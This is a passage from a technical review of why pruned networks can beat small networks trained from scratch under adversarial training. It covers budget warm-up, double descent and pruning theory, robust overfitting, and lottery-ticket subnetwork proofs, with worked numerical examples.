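A classifier with one feature and one weight *w* shows how this happens. Suppose that every example of one class has the feature value +1 and every example of the other has −1, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of *wx*. The usual logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−*w*)) for both classes. An attacker with budget ε moves each example towards the other class, and for positive *w* the worst-case loss becomes

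$$\log\big(1 + e^{-w(1-\epsilon)}\big)$$

When *w* is negative, the classifier swaps the classes, and the loss is always above log 2, its value at *w* = 0.

| Weight *w* | No attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.474 | 0.644 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.598 | 0.913 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.127 | 0.513 | 1.171 |

When the attacker's budget is below 1, a larger weight always lowers the loss. When it is above 1, any positive weight raises the loss, and the minimum is at *w* = 0. No robust classifier exists in this second case, because the attacker can push each class past the midpoint, so the zero weight is not a failure of training.

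The relevant case for small networks is a budget ε just under 1, where a robust classifier exists but the loss has little slope to guide training towards it. At *w* = 0, the slope in the direction of positive weights is −(1 − ε)/2. This is −0.5 without an attack and −0.05 when ε is 0.9, so gradient descent starts ten times more slowly under that attack.

Liu and colleagues observed a similar pattern in deep networks, which the theorem does not cover. Most deep networks start with weights close to zero. During the first 2,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, a larger budget gave smaller gradients, and the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly.

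Late in training they found the opposite problem. Larger budgets gave larger gradients, and the weights were still bouncing around at the end. The one-feature case shows why. As *w* passes from negative to positive, the best attack reverses direction and the slope jumps from −(1 + ε)/2 to −(1 − ε)/2, a jump of exactly ε. Liu and colleagues proved a general version for any two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂, where 𝓛 is the worst-case training loss and *A* and *B* are constants of the network:

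$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_\epsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_\epsilon(\theta_2)\| \le A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\epsilon B$$

On a smooth surface, the gradients at two nearby points are nearly equal. Here the term 2ε*B* remains however close the points are, so the gradient can change suddenly, and a larger attack budget allows a larger change. To check this explanation, the researchers moved a trained network's weights a short way in opposite directions and compared the attacks on the two versions. The attacks differed greatly when the weights were moved along the most sharply curved direction, but were nearly the same when the weights were moved along a random one.

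Narrow networks can also fail to train because every neuron in a layer dies. A neuron with the standard activation is "dead" if it outputs zero for every training input. Adversarial training tends to produce dead neurons, because no perturbation within the budget can change their output. If a whole layer is dead, the layers after it receive no information about the input, and the layers before it receive no gradient. The network can then learn only a constant answer, as the LeNets that failed in 2019 did.

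As a rough illustration, suppose that each filter in a layer dies independently with probability one half. In a layer with two filters, like the first layer of the width-1 LeNet, both would die one time in four. In a layer with 32 filters, all of them would die about once in four billion. Real filters do not die independently, but the comparison shows how extra width can protect a network even if the final classifier doesn't need it. Liu and colleagues state that smaller models are more likely to have dead layers, but the experiment they cite for this measured test error and did not count dead layers.

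### Raising the budget during training

Their remedy, which they call warm-up, is to start with little or no attack and raise the budget gradually. In the one-feature case, the weight can grow quickly while ε is near zero. If it has reached 4 by the time ε is 0.9, the loss is 0.513. A classifier trained against the full budget from the start would begin at a loss of 0.693 and improve very slowly.

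They tried two schedules. In epoch *d* (the *d*th pass through the data) of a warm-up lasting *D* epochs, the budget is

$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}(d) = \epsilon_{\max}\frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \epsilon_{\cos}(d) = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{2}\Big(1 - \cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

until it reaches the target, where it stays. For MNIST the target was 0.4 and the maximum was 0.8 in the linear schedule, so the budget reached its target halfway through the warm-up. In the cosine schedule the maximum was 0.6, and the budget reached the target after about 61% of the period. On CIFAR-10 both schedules had a target of 8/255 and a maximum of 16/255.

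The next table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent for single networks. Robust accuracy is the lowest result from the five attacks that Liu and colleagues ran.

| Network | Constant budget | Cosine warm-up | Linear warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.44/80.42 | 98.92/83.22 | 98.94/82.95 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 71.75/41.35 | 74.94/41.12 | 76.44/41.61 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.38/42.74 | 81.57/43.84 | 81.45/44.31 |

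In these fairly wide networks, which also train at a constant budget, budget warm-up adds one to three points of robust accuracy for LeNet and ResNet-18. For VGG, it raises clean accuracy but barely changes robust accuracy. Warming up the learning rate instead did not have the same effect on MNIST. A low final rate gave worse results than budget warm-up, and some runs with higher rates failed to converge.

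The MNIST results also suggest that accuracy under PGD overstates robustness on that dataset. At a constant budget, the LeNet scored 91.42% under the PGD attack used in training but 80.42% under Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Ye and colleagues used a smaller budget of 0.3, so their MNIST figures may be less inflated, but they did not run a gradient-free attack.

In the paper's appendix, Liu and colleagues report the most informative experiment for the optimisation account. They trained LeNets of different widths on MNIST, using the architecture of Ye and colleagues and a budget of 0.4. At widths 2 and 4, training with a constant budget failed to converge, but networks of the same widths reached competitive accuracy with either warm-up schedule. Because the widths and final budget were the same, a lack of capacity cannot explain the failures. Liu and colleagues drew the same conclusion,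 and cited pruned networks as further evidence that small networks have good solutions that training at a constant budget fails to find.

### Large networks that fail

Warm-up is still used. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024), for instance, includes a schedule that raises the budget linearly from 0 to 8/255. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which warm-up helped ResNets trained from scratch only a little, but improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

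Their own experiments show that large networks can stall too. They took networks that others had trained on ordinary images and fine-tuned them adversarially for new tasks. One task was to tell apart similar types of aircraft. Swin, a large vision transformer, reached only 4.2/2.7 with a constant budget of 8/255. It reached 69.2/22.4 when the early epochs had no attack and the budget then rose steadily to 8/255. At a constant budget of 4/255, some networks took more than 30 epochs to begin learning the aircraft task, and longer delays generally came with worse final results.

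Extra parameters alone therefore do not prevent training from stalling, at least when it starts from weights that suit ordinary images. Warm-up does not always improve robustness. In dog-breed recognition at 8/255, it raised Swin's clean accuracy from 46.1% to 60.5% but lowered its robust accuracy from 11.1% to 8.7%.

Whether extra parameters make adversarial training easier depends on the attack used in training, and they can even cause training to fail. Training with a one-step attack takes less compute, but the network may learn to resist that attack while remaining defenceless against stronger ones. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that one such method worked on an 18-layer ResNet but left a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10, with 0% robust accuracy under the stronger PGD attack. With a smoother activation function and a larger stride (the spacing at which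 filters scan the image), the larger network reached 47.3% under AutoAttack.

### How much of the advantage is left for pruning

If warm-up lets small networks train, it may also remove much of the advantage of pruning. A limited search of papers published up to 2026 found no direct comparison between a small network trained with warm-up and a pruned network of the same size. Liu and colleagues did not include pruned networks, and Ye and colleagues trained their small networks at a constant budget.

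In 11 of the 30 comparisons from 2019, the network trained from scratch gave the same answer for every input, and pruning raised robust accuracy by up to 83 points. In the other 19, pruning raised it by only 0.4 to 3.6 points. Warm-up cured this kind of training failure at widths 2 and 4. If it also works at width 1, pruning's advantage could shrink to a few points there too.

Warm-up might account for some of those few points as well. Ye and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained a ResNet-18 at half its standard width on CIFAR-10, with the same budget and nearly the same PGD test. Ye and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 47.28% to 48.00% by pruning from the full width. Liu and colleagues raised it from 45.00% to 46.54% with linear warm-up, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points between runs. The comparison is rough because the groups trained their networks differently,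 which is also why the starting figures differ. It suggests that, at this size, a better budget schedule can raise robust accuracy at least as much as pruning from a larger network. Pruning raised clean accuracy more, by 4.6 points against 0.1 for warm-up.

Warm-up and pruning could also work together. Warm-up might improve the parent as much as the small network, and the gap would then remain. A fair experiment would use the same warm-up schedule for both, include LeNets of widths 1 and 2, and give each method the same total training time. If the gap closed, the main benefit of the larger parent would have been to get training started.

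## How fitting a larger model first can improve the weights that are kept

Pruning also brought small gains in the 2019 comparisons where the small network had trained successfully from scratch, so a failure to start learning can't explain those gains. Another possible explanation, the generalisation account, is that a small model leaves out part of what determines the right answer, which distorts the weights it does have. A larger model leaves out less, so its weights may be more accurate, and some of that accuracy may survive when most of the weights are deleted. Researchers have worked this out mainly for linear regression, where they can calculate the expected error exactly.

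### Why a large parent need not overfit

A large parent often does reasonably well on new data, even though it can have enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, including errors in the labels. As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak near the size at which it first fits the training data exactly, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the curve for linear regression. The outcome is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian features, each with variance 1, plus label noise with variance σ². The model uses *p* of the features and has *n* training examples. If *p* is larger than *n*, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the model takes the minimum-norm solution, which is the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent that starts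 from zero ends at the same solution. Let *B* be the sum of the squared true weights of the features that the model uses, and *M* the same sum for the features it misses. The expected squared error on new data is

$$E = \begin{cases} (M + \sigma^2)\left(1 + \dfrac{p}{n-p-1}\right) & \text{if } p \le n-2 \\[2ex] B\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{p}\right) + (M + \sigma^2)\left(1 + \dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\right) & \text{if } p \ge n+2 \end{cases}$$

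and it is infinite in between. In one of their examples there are 100 features and 40 training examples, the squared true weights add up to 1, σ² is 0.04, and the model's features are a random selection. The formula then gives these errors:

| Features used | 0 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 1.04 | 1.72 | 3.21 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 1.57 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

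Near 40 features, essentially only one set of weights fits the data, and it may need very large values to reproduce the noise. With 100 features, many sets fit, and the one with the smallest values spreads the noise thinly over all the weights.

A larger model has the advantage only when we don't know which features matter. Belkin and colleagues also considered a model that adds features in order of importance, with squared true weights that fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The best such model uses only 14 features and has an error of 0.12, while the model with all 100 has an error of 0.67.

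Overfitting is "benign" when a model fits noisy data perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions for this. Roughly, the data must vary mostly in a few directions and slightly in a very large number of others. These other directions can absorb the noise without much effect on predictions. In deep networks, the peak in test error is often missing. According to *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), test error usually keeps falling as the network grows, unless the training labels contain noise.

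### An example with three features

None of this shows that a large model is still good after most of its weights are removed. *Provable Benefits of Overparameterization in Model Compression* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2021) addresses that problem, starting with a simple argument that is easy to put into numbers.

Suppose that

$$y = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$$

where the features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. There is no label noise, there are 12 training examples, and the final model may use only two features. The best choice is obviously *x*₁ and *x*₂.

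When a model is fitted to *x*₁ and *x*₂ alone, *x*₃ acts as noise. In 12 examples, *x*₃ will correlate slightly with the other two features by chance, so the fitted weights will differ slightly from the true values of 3 and 2. The formula above, with *M* = 1, *p* = 2 and *n* = 12, gives an expected error of 1 + 2/9, or about 1.22. A model fitted to all three features recovers the weights 3, 2 and 1 exactly, because there is no noise left. Dropping *x*₃ from this model leaves the weights 3 and 2, and the error is exactly 1, the variance of the missing feature.

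Label noise weakens the effect. If the noise has variance σ², errors in the two kept weights add 2(1 + σ²)/9 to the small model's expected error and σ²/4 to the pruned model's. Pruning is better when σ² is below 8. Above that, estimating a third weight from such noisy data adds more error than it removes.

The larger model in this example has three weights and 12 examples, so it is not overparameterised. When a model has more weights than examples, even noise-free data can't determine the true weights, and the minimum-norm solution will generally differ from them. It is not obvious that pruning that solution would help.

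### Pruning with more features than examples

The theorem of Chang and colleagues covers this harder case. In their linear Gaussian model, the outcome is again a weighted sum of Gaussian features plus noise, but the features may have different variances. The parent is the minimum-norm solution over all *p* features, with *p* larger than *n*, and pruning keeps *s* of them. They study three pruning rules:

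- Magnitude pruning keeps the largest fitted weights.
- Hessian pruning multiplies each fitted weight by the standard deviation of its feature and keeps the weights with the largest products. A large weight on a feature that hardly varies has little effect on the output, and this rule allows for that.
- Oracle pruning keeps the features that really are the most important, those with the largest product of variance and squared true weight. Nobody could use it in practice, but it separates errors in the choice of features from errors in their weights.

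The theorem describes how the fitted weights scatter around the true ones when *n*, *p* and *s* are all large and in fixed proportion. It assumes uncorrelated features. If a feature has variance *v* and true weight *b*, its fitted weight is, on average,

$$\frac{\xi v}{1 + \xi v}\, b$$

with a random error on top. The number ξ is the same for all features, and its value makes the shrinkage factors ξ*v*/(1 + ξ*v*) average *n*/*p*. Features that vary a lot therefore keep most of their weight, and the shrinkage falls mainly on the others.

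One of their examples, scaled to 1,000 features, has 300 training examples and a target of 100 features. All the true weights are 1, but 100 features have variance 25 and the other 900 have variance 1. The formulas give ξ ≈ 0.31, so the fit recovers on average 88% of each important weight and 24% of each minor one. Without label noise, the errors are:

| Method | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
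| True weights on the best 100 features | 900 |
| Fit all 1,000 features, keep the best 100 | about 1,190 |
| Fit only the best 100 features | about 1,350 |

So fitting all the features and then pruning beats fitting only the best ones, even when those are known in advance. In the small fit, the 900 missing features act as noise with a variance of 900. The large fit includes those features, so it can account for part of that variation.

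Hessian pruning gets much of this benefit without the advance knowledge. Its scores average 4.4 for the important features and 0.24 for the minor ones, so it rarely ranks a minor feature above an important one. With magnitude pruning, the averages are only 0.88 and 0.24, and the random errors are large enough to push dozens of minor features above many important ones.

However, this result depends on the features having unequal variances. Suppose instead that all features have variance 1 and the important ones stand out by having a true weight of 5. Every fitted weight then shrinks to 30% of its true value on average. By the same formulas, oracle pruning of the large fit has an error of about 2,200, while fitting the best 100 features alone still gives about 1,350. The weights from the large fit are therefore worse than those from the small one, although they may still be useful for choosing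 which features to keep.

### What retraining adds and removes

Engineers nearly always train a pruned network further. In linear regression, refitting after pruning can undo the benefit of fitting the larger model first. Refitting the model with weights 3 and 2 on *x*₁ and *x*₂ raises the error from 1 back to 1.22, because a least-squares fit depends only on which features remain, not on their earlier weights. In the example with 1,000 features, refitting raises the error from about 1,190 back to 1,350.

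Correlated features change the picture. Chang and colleagues prove a lemma for the extreme case in which all features are multiples of one underlying variable. Let ζ be the share of the features' total variance that belongs to the ones kept, and *S* the variance of the part of the outcome that the features explain. The expected error beyond the unavoidable label noise is

$$\frac{\zeta^2\sigma^2}{n-2} + (1-\zeta)^2 S \quad \text{before retraining, and} \quad \frac{\sigma^2}{n-2} \quad \text{after it.}$$

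If a model has four copies of the same feature, the minimum-norm solution divides the weight equally among them, so keeping only one copy gives predictions that are a quarter of the correct value. With *S* = 1, σ² = 1 and 102 examples, the error is 0.563 before retraining and 0.01 after it, because retraining lets the remaining copy take on the weight of the other three.

Neurons in a network overlap heavily in what they respond to, so real networks should be closer to this second case. Chang and colleagues tested an intermediate case, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. They fitted the output weights to 200 examples, kept 20, 40 or 80 neurons and refitted. The pruned network's error was lowest when the parent network had far more neurons than there were examples. Since refitting discards the old weights, the larger parent can have helped only by offering more neurons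 to choose from. The benefit therefore comes from selection, as in greedy methods that build a small network neuron by neuron, rather than from denoising. A deep network may retain something of its starting weights during fine-tuning, so it could benefit from both selection and denoising.

### Wider parents for the same small ResNet

The same group also compared parent networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-20, a 20-layer relative of the networks in the 2019 experiments. The three target sizes were about 28,000, 70,000 and 109,000 non-zero weights, which match dense networks with widths of 5, 8 and 10 filters. For each target, they trained parents of increasing width, removed the smallest weights until the target number remained, and retrained the rest. Training ran for 1,000 epochs without adversarial attacks.

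For all three targets, test error fell as the parent got wider, except for a rise around the width at which parents begin to fit the training set perfectly. The best result always came from a wide, overparameterised parent. With 109,000 weights, the pruned network was about as accurate as its parent.

The overparameterisation claim predicts this trend, but Ye and colleagues did not find it for their smallest ResNet, where a parent of width 16 gave no better result than one of width 2. Adversarial training is one difference between the experiments. Another is that Ye and colleagues removed whole filters, so all their width-1 networks had the same shape. Chang and colleagues removed individual weights, so the same number of weights could spread over more filters when the parent was wider. Their trend could come from this wider spread as well as from better-estimated weights.

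Longer training may also contribute to the gap between pruned and small dense networks, though not to the trend with parent width, since all the parents had the same schedule. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) repeated the whole pruning schedule for a VGG-16 without removing any weights. This dense network was as accurate as any pruned one that had more than 1% of its weights left. On correctly labelled data, then, pruned networks improved on their parents because of the extra training.

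### When pruning makes overfitting worse

Double descent also suggests a danger in pruning, because removing weights from a very large parent that sits beyond the peak might bring it back there. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that this happens. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after replacing 20%, 40% or 80% of the training labels with wrong ones. They then pruned the networks in rounds, each time removing a fifth of the remaining weights and retraining.

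Light pruning changed little. With more pruning, the network still fitted most of the training labels, but its test accuracy dropped. With more still, it could no longer memorise the wrong labels, and test accuracy rose, often well above the unpruned network's. At extreme sparsities, both training and test accuracy collapsed. The dip in test accuracy appeared with magnitude, gradient-based and even random pruning, whether the surviving weights were fine-tuned or reset.

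He et al. suggest that the distance between a network's initial and final weights explains the curve. On MNIST this distance peaked at about the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest, but on the CIFAR datasets the peak was much less clear.

These findings are compatible with those of Chang and colleagues, who varied the parent for a fixed target, whereas He and colleagues varied the target for a fixed parent. Together, the results imply that a wide parent can help at one target size, even though a slightly larger target could give a worse network. The dip did not appear without label noise in the experiments by He and colleagues, and it nearly vanished when they used each network's best accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy.

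### From clean error to robust error

All these results concern clean error. To illustrate the effect of an attack, suppose that in the example with three features an attacker can move each feature by up to 0.1 without changing the correct answer. For a linear model with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the worst change adds 0.1 × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|) to the size of the error. The expected squared error then rises from 1 to 2.05 for the pruned model and from 1.22 to 2.35 for the model fitted to two features. The pruned model still has the lower expected error. But denoising makes its weights more accurate without making them smaller, so both models have weights close to 3 and 2, and the attack does about as much damage to each.

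Benign overfitting can make a model less robust to attack. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that when an overparameterised linear regression model fits noise, its adversarial error can grow very large even though its clean error stays low. The model can fit the noise along directions in which normal inputs hardly vary, which does no harm until an attacker moves an input along them. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about neural networks trained on noisy labels. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that if inputs come from a bounded region, every classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly has large adversarial error. In its experiments, natural labelling mistakes did less damage than random ones. A parent network that performs very well on clean data may therefore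 be vulnerable to attack. Pruning might remove the weights that absorbed the noise, but none of these three papers shows that it does.

Some theory addresses pruning and robustness, but it compares a pruned network with its parent. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) argues that sparse networks are more robust than dense ones until they become too sparse to do the task. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning steadily improves a certified guarantee for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. However, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the controller still works, since a network with no weights left would have a perfect guarantee and be useless. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot, performance under attack collapsed once pruning passed 50%. Chang and colleagues' theorem keeps the target size fixed while the parent grows, and a limited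 search found no version of it for adversarial error.

Experiments also suggest that sparsity reduces robustness more than clean accuracy. *HYDRA* (2020) trained a small VGG from scratch with 75% of its weights missing, against adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. This network kept only 74% of the dense network's robust accuracy, while clean accuracy fell more slowly as sparsity increased.

### Overfitting in adversarial training

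Overfitting is a much bigger problem in adversarial training than in ordinary training, so a method that reduces it could matter more there. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although accuracy on the attacked training images kept improving. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They called this robust overfitting. Early stopping, which keeps the network from the best point in training, worked as well as almost every more elaborate remedy they tried.

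Wider networks overfitted too, but they were still more robust, both at their best point in training and at the end. This supports the idea that a wide parent performs better under attack, but it isn't evidence that the advantage survives pruning. The final accuracies followed a double descent curve as width increased, though the curve also depends on the activation function. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the dip disappeared with a smoother activation function, and a network with a width factor of 4 matched one with a width factor of 15 that used the standard activation.

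In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) traced the overfitting to the labels. An attack can make a picture of a cat look a little more like a dog, but adversarial training still labels it as certainly a cat. If the attack gives every image a 10% chance of belonging to another class, the effect is like mislabelling at least 10% of the images. To check this, they attacked a set of training images once and then trained on them in the ordinary way. This also produced overfitting, but adding random noise to the images did not.

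If Dong and colleagues are right, sparse double descent could occur in adversarial training even when the original labels are correct, although He and colleagues saw it only with noisy labels. Moderate pruning would then worsen robust overfitting, and heavy pruning would relieve it.

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on whether sparsity helps. They trained ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and compared several ways of removing 90% of its weights. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under a 20-step PGD attack, at the best point in training and at the end. It also gives the final gap between training and test images in percentage points.

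| Network | Best | Final | Training–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dense network | 51.10 | 43.61 | 38.82 |
| Small dense network with as many weights as the pruned ones | 46.81 | 45.48 | 13.86 |
| Magnitude pruning of the trained dense network | 49.31 | 46.11 | 19.05 |
| Random pruning | 47.09 | 44.97 | 15.11 |
| Random pruning with a planned share for each layer | 49.74 | 48.05 | 15.95 |

Every smaller network overfitted less than the full one. The smaller networks were all more robust than the full one at the end of training, but less robust when each was measured at its best point in training. Sparsity therefore partly has the same effect as early stopping, and much of its apparent benefit disappears when both networks stop training at the right time. Ye and colleagues chose their stopping points by test loss, so reduced overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the advantage they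 found.

These results do not show a dip like the one He and colleagues reported, and neither do the results with 80% of the weights removed, where magnitude pruning ended at 45.02%. The dip can be narrow, so two sparsities are too few to rule it out.

Magnitude pruning beat the small dense network by 2.5 points at the best point in training and by 0.6 at the end. But the network in the last row of the table matched magnitude pruning at the best point and beat it at the end, without a trained parent. Chen and colleagues removed its weights at random before training, using a formula to set how many to leave in each layer, and used about a sixth of the computation. *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) offers some theoretical support for this. In their model, removing more weights before training improves the guarantee on test error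 up to a threshold, but removing a much larger fraction can leave a network that memorises noise and does no better than guessing.

In this network, a wide, sparse layout gave about three points more robust accuracy than a narrow, dense one, and fitting the larger model first added no measurable gain. The denoising effect may still help networks that keep the larger model's weights, but the experiments with an attacker have not yet isolated it.

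## Why a larger network contains more good subnetworks

A larger parent could also help by offering more subnetworks to choose from (the selection account). Pruning picks one of the many small networks inside the parent, and the more candidates of the right size there are, the better the best one is likely to be. Chang and colleagues refitted the weights after pruning in their random-feature experiment, so selection was the only way the larger parent could have helped there.

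The number of candidate subnetworks grows very fast with the size of the network. There are 924 ways to keep six weights out of 12, 134,596 ways with 24 weights, and over 12 million with 48. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) gives the chance that none is good enough as roughly (1 − *q*)^*S*, where *S* is the number of candidates and *q* is the probability that each is good enough. When *q* is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one good candidate is about 1% with 12 weights, 74% with 24, and almost 100% with 48. This is only an intuition, because the formula treats the candidates as independent although they share weights.

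### Lottery tickets

In Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, winning tickets are subnetworks that train well from their original starting values. According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the usual way to find one is to train the full network, remove the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their starting values, often over several rounds.

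The strong form of the hypothesis does without training the weights at all. Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a sufficiently overparameterised random network contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of parameters. They looked for it with an algorithm called edge-popup, which gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. The weights never change, but gradient descent adjusts the scores. For a weight *w* from neuron *u* to neuron *v*, the update is

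$$s \leftarrow s - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, Z_u\, w$$

where *Z*ᵤ is the output of *u*, *I*ᵥ is the input to *v*, and α is the learning rate. The score rises if the weight's contribution would move *v*'s input in the direction that lowers the loss. Weights outside the current subnetwork get updates too, so they can return.

In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet with fewer parameters. The search took 100 passes through the data and is itself a form of training, applied to the mask instead of the weights, although papers often call such subnetworks "untrained".

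### The subset-sum argument

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof of the strong form. It showed that a random network can be pruned to imitate any target network with bounded weights, matching one weight at a time. If random weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each has a probability of about ε of landing within ε of the wanted value, so a match to within 0.01 takes about 100 random weights on average. Repeating this for every weight in every layer requires a parent wider than the target by a factor of order *d*⁴*l*², where *d* is the target's width and *l* its depth, even before allowing for the precision.

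Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced this factor to a logarithm by keeping several random weights and using their sum. Suppose the wanted weight is 0.37 and the parent offers five random weights:

0.82, −0.57, 0.31, −0.13, 0.64

For a target weight of 0.37, the closest single weight is 0.31, which is off by 0.06. Keeping −0.57, 0.31 and 0.64 gives a sum of 0.38, which is off by 0.01. Five weights have 32 subsets, and each extra weight doubles that number. Choosing a subset with a given sum is the subset-sum problem, whose random version mathematicians have studied since the 1980s, as *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) notes. George Lueker proved that a number of random weights proportional to log(1/ε) is very likely to be enough to get within ε of the target. Improving the precision from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore takes about twice as many weights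 when they can be added, compared with 100 times as many when only one may be kept.

A network can't add up its weights directly, so the proof replaces each layer of the target with two layers of the parent. Each neuron in the extra layer creates a path from an input to an output, and the strength of the path is the product of two random weights. The paths add up at the output. Because the standard activation passes only positive values, one group of paths handles positive inputs and another handles negative ones. All the outputs of a layer can share the same extra neurons, which keeps the parent from growing further. With failure probability δ, a parent twice as deep as the target is wide enough if its width is of order

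$$d \log\frac{d\,l}{\min(\epsilon, \delta)}$$

A counting argument shows why the logarithm can't be avoided in a two-layer parent. A parent with *N* weights has 2^*N* masks. A target layer with *d*² weights, each set to a precision of ε, can take roughly (1/ε)^(*d*²) distinguishable forms. The parent needs at least one mask for each form, so *N* must be at least of order *d*² log(1/ε).

The result also applies to robustness, because the error bound covers every input in a bounded region, including attacked ones. If the target network scores the correct class more than 2ε above every other class under any allowed attack, the pruned network will give the same answers. This requires that a robust network of the target's size exists, which depends on whether a network of that size has enough capacity.

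But the copy can be larger than the target network it copies. Pensia and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with 397,000 weights and 97.19% accuracy. For each weight, the method could choose from about 21 random coefficients. The copy matched the classifier's accuracy but used 3,725,871 coefficients, or about nine per weight. The construction by Malach and colleagues keeps the copy's size within a constant factor of the target's but needs a far wider parent. A wider parent therefore allows a sparser copy, which is the closest this theory comes to predicting an effect of parent size at a fixed target size.

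Both proofs concern unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights. Malach and colleagues showed that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is much weaker, because it can do no more than training the output weights while the first layer stays random. Approximating even a single neuron that way can require exponentially many neurons or extremely large weights.

### Greedy forward selection

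Most engineers prune a trained parent, not a random one. Ye, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist*, studied this case for two-layer networks whose output is the average of their neurons' outputs. Their method starts with an empty network and adds one neuron at a time from the parent:

$$i^* = \arg\min_{i}\; L\big(f_{S \cup \{i\}}\big), \qquad S \leftarrow S \cup \{i^*\}$$

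Here *S* is the list of neurons chosen so far, *f* is the network that averages them, and *L* is the squared error of *f* on the training data. The rule can choose the same neuron more than once, which gives that neuron more weight in the average.

After *n* choices, the loss is at most of order 1/*n* above the best that any weighted average of the parent's neurons could achieve. If the parent is sufficiently overparameterised, the loss is of order 1/*n*². Earlier theory gives a rate of 1/*n*, plus a small constant, for a network of *n* neurons trained directly by gradient descent. At these rates, going from 10 neurons to 100 would cut the loss a hundredfold with selection but only tenfold with direct training.

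A case with one training example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the correct output is 0.3, and the parent has some neurons that output 0 and others that output 1. The greedy rule picks whichever kind brings the average closer to 0.3, so after *n* choices the average is off by at most 1/(2*n*). With 100 neurons, the squared error is at most 0.000025. If the neurons were drawn at random, with a 30% chance of drawing a 1, the expected squared error would be 0.21/*n*, or 0.0021 for 100 neurons. In the theory for direct training, the neurons of a trained network behave much like random draws from an infinitely wide network.

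The overparameterisation assumption is that some weighted average of the parent's neurons fits the training labels exactly, and that some weighted average still would if the labels changed slightly in any direction. In the example, 0.3 satisfies this because it lies strictly between 0 and 1. In general, the parent needs more independent neurons than training examples, so for CIFAR-10 its hidden layer would need over 50,000 neurons. Ye, Gong and colleagues proved that a wide enough network meets the condition after training by gradient descent. They also proved this for an untrained parent, but didn't specify how wide it would have to be.

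Ye, Gong and colleagues describe selection as provably better than direct training, but both rates are upper limits on the loss, so direct training could do better than its limit. In their simulation with a parent of 1,000 neurons, the two methods followed the predicted rates. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, new data or attacks. It also doesn't apply to methods that start with the full network and remove neurons, such as magnitude pruning. They found simple cases where even removing the least useful neuron at each step fails to achieve these rates.

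For deep networks, they applied the greedy rule layer by layer and then fine-tuned the result. They also tested the effect of parent size on ImageNet, without attacks, using MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones. They measured size by the number of operations needed to classify an image.

| Parent's operations (millions) | Pruned network's operations (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
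| 320 | 96 | 66.2 |
| 220 | 96 | 65.6 |
| 108 | 97 | 64.9 |

The largest parent gave the best result, although tripling the parent's size added only 1.3 points. Selection may not fully explain the result, since the pruned networks also inherited the parent's weights. When Ye, Gong and colleagues retrained pruned MobileNets from new random weights, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.6 points, with the largest drop in the smallest network.

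### Robust subnetworks of random networks

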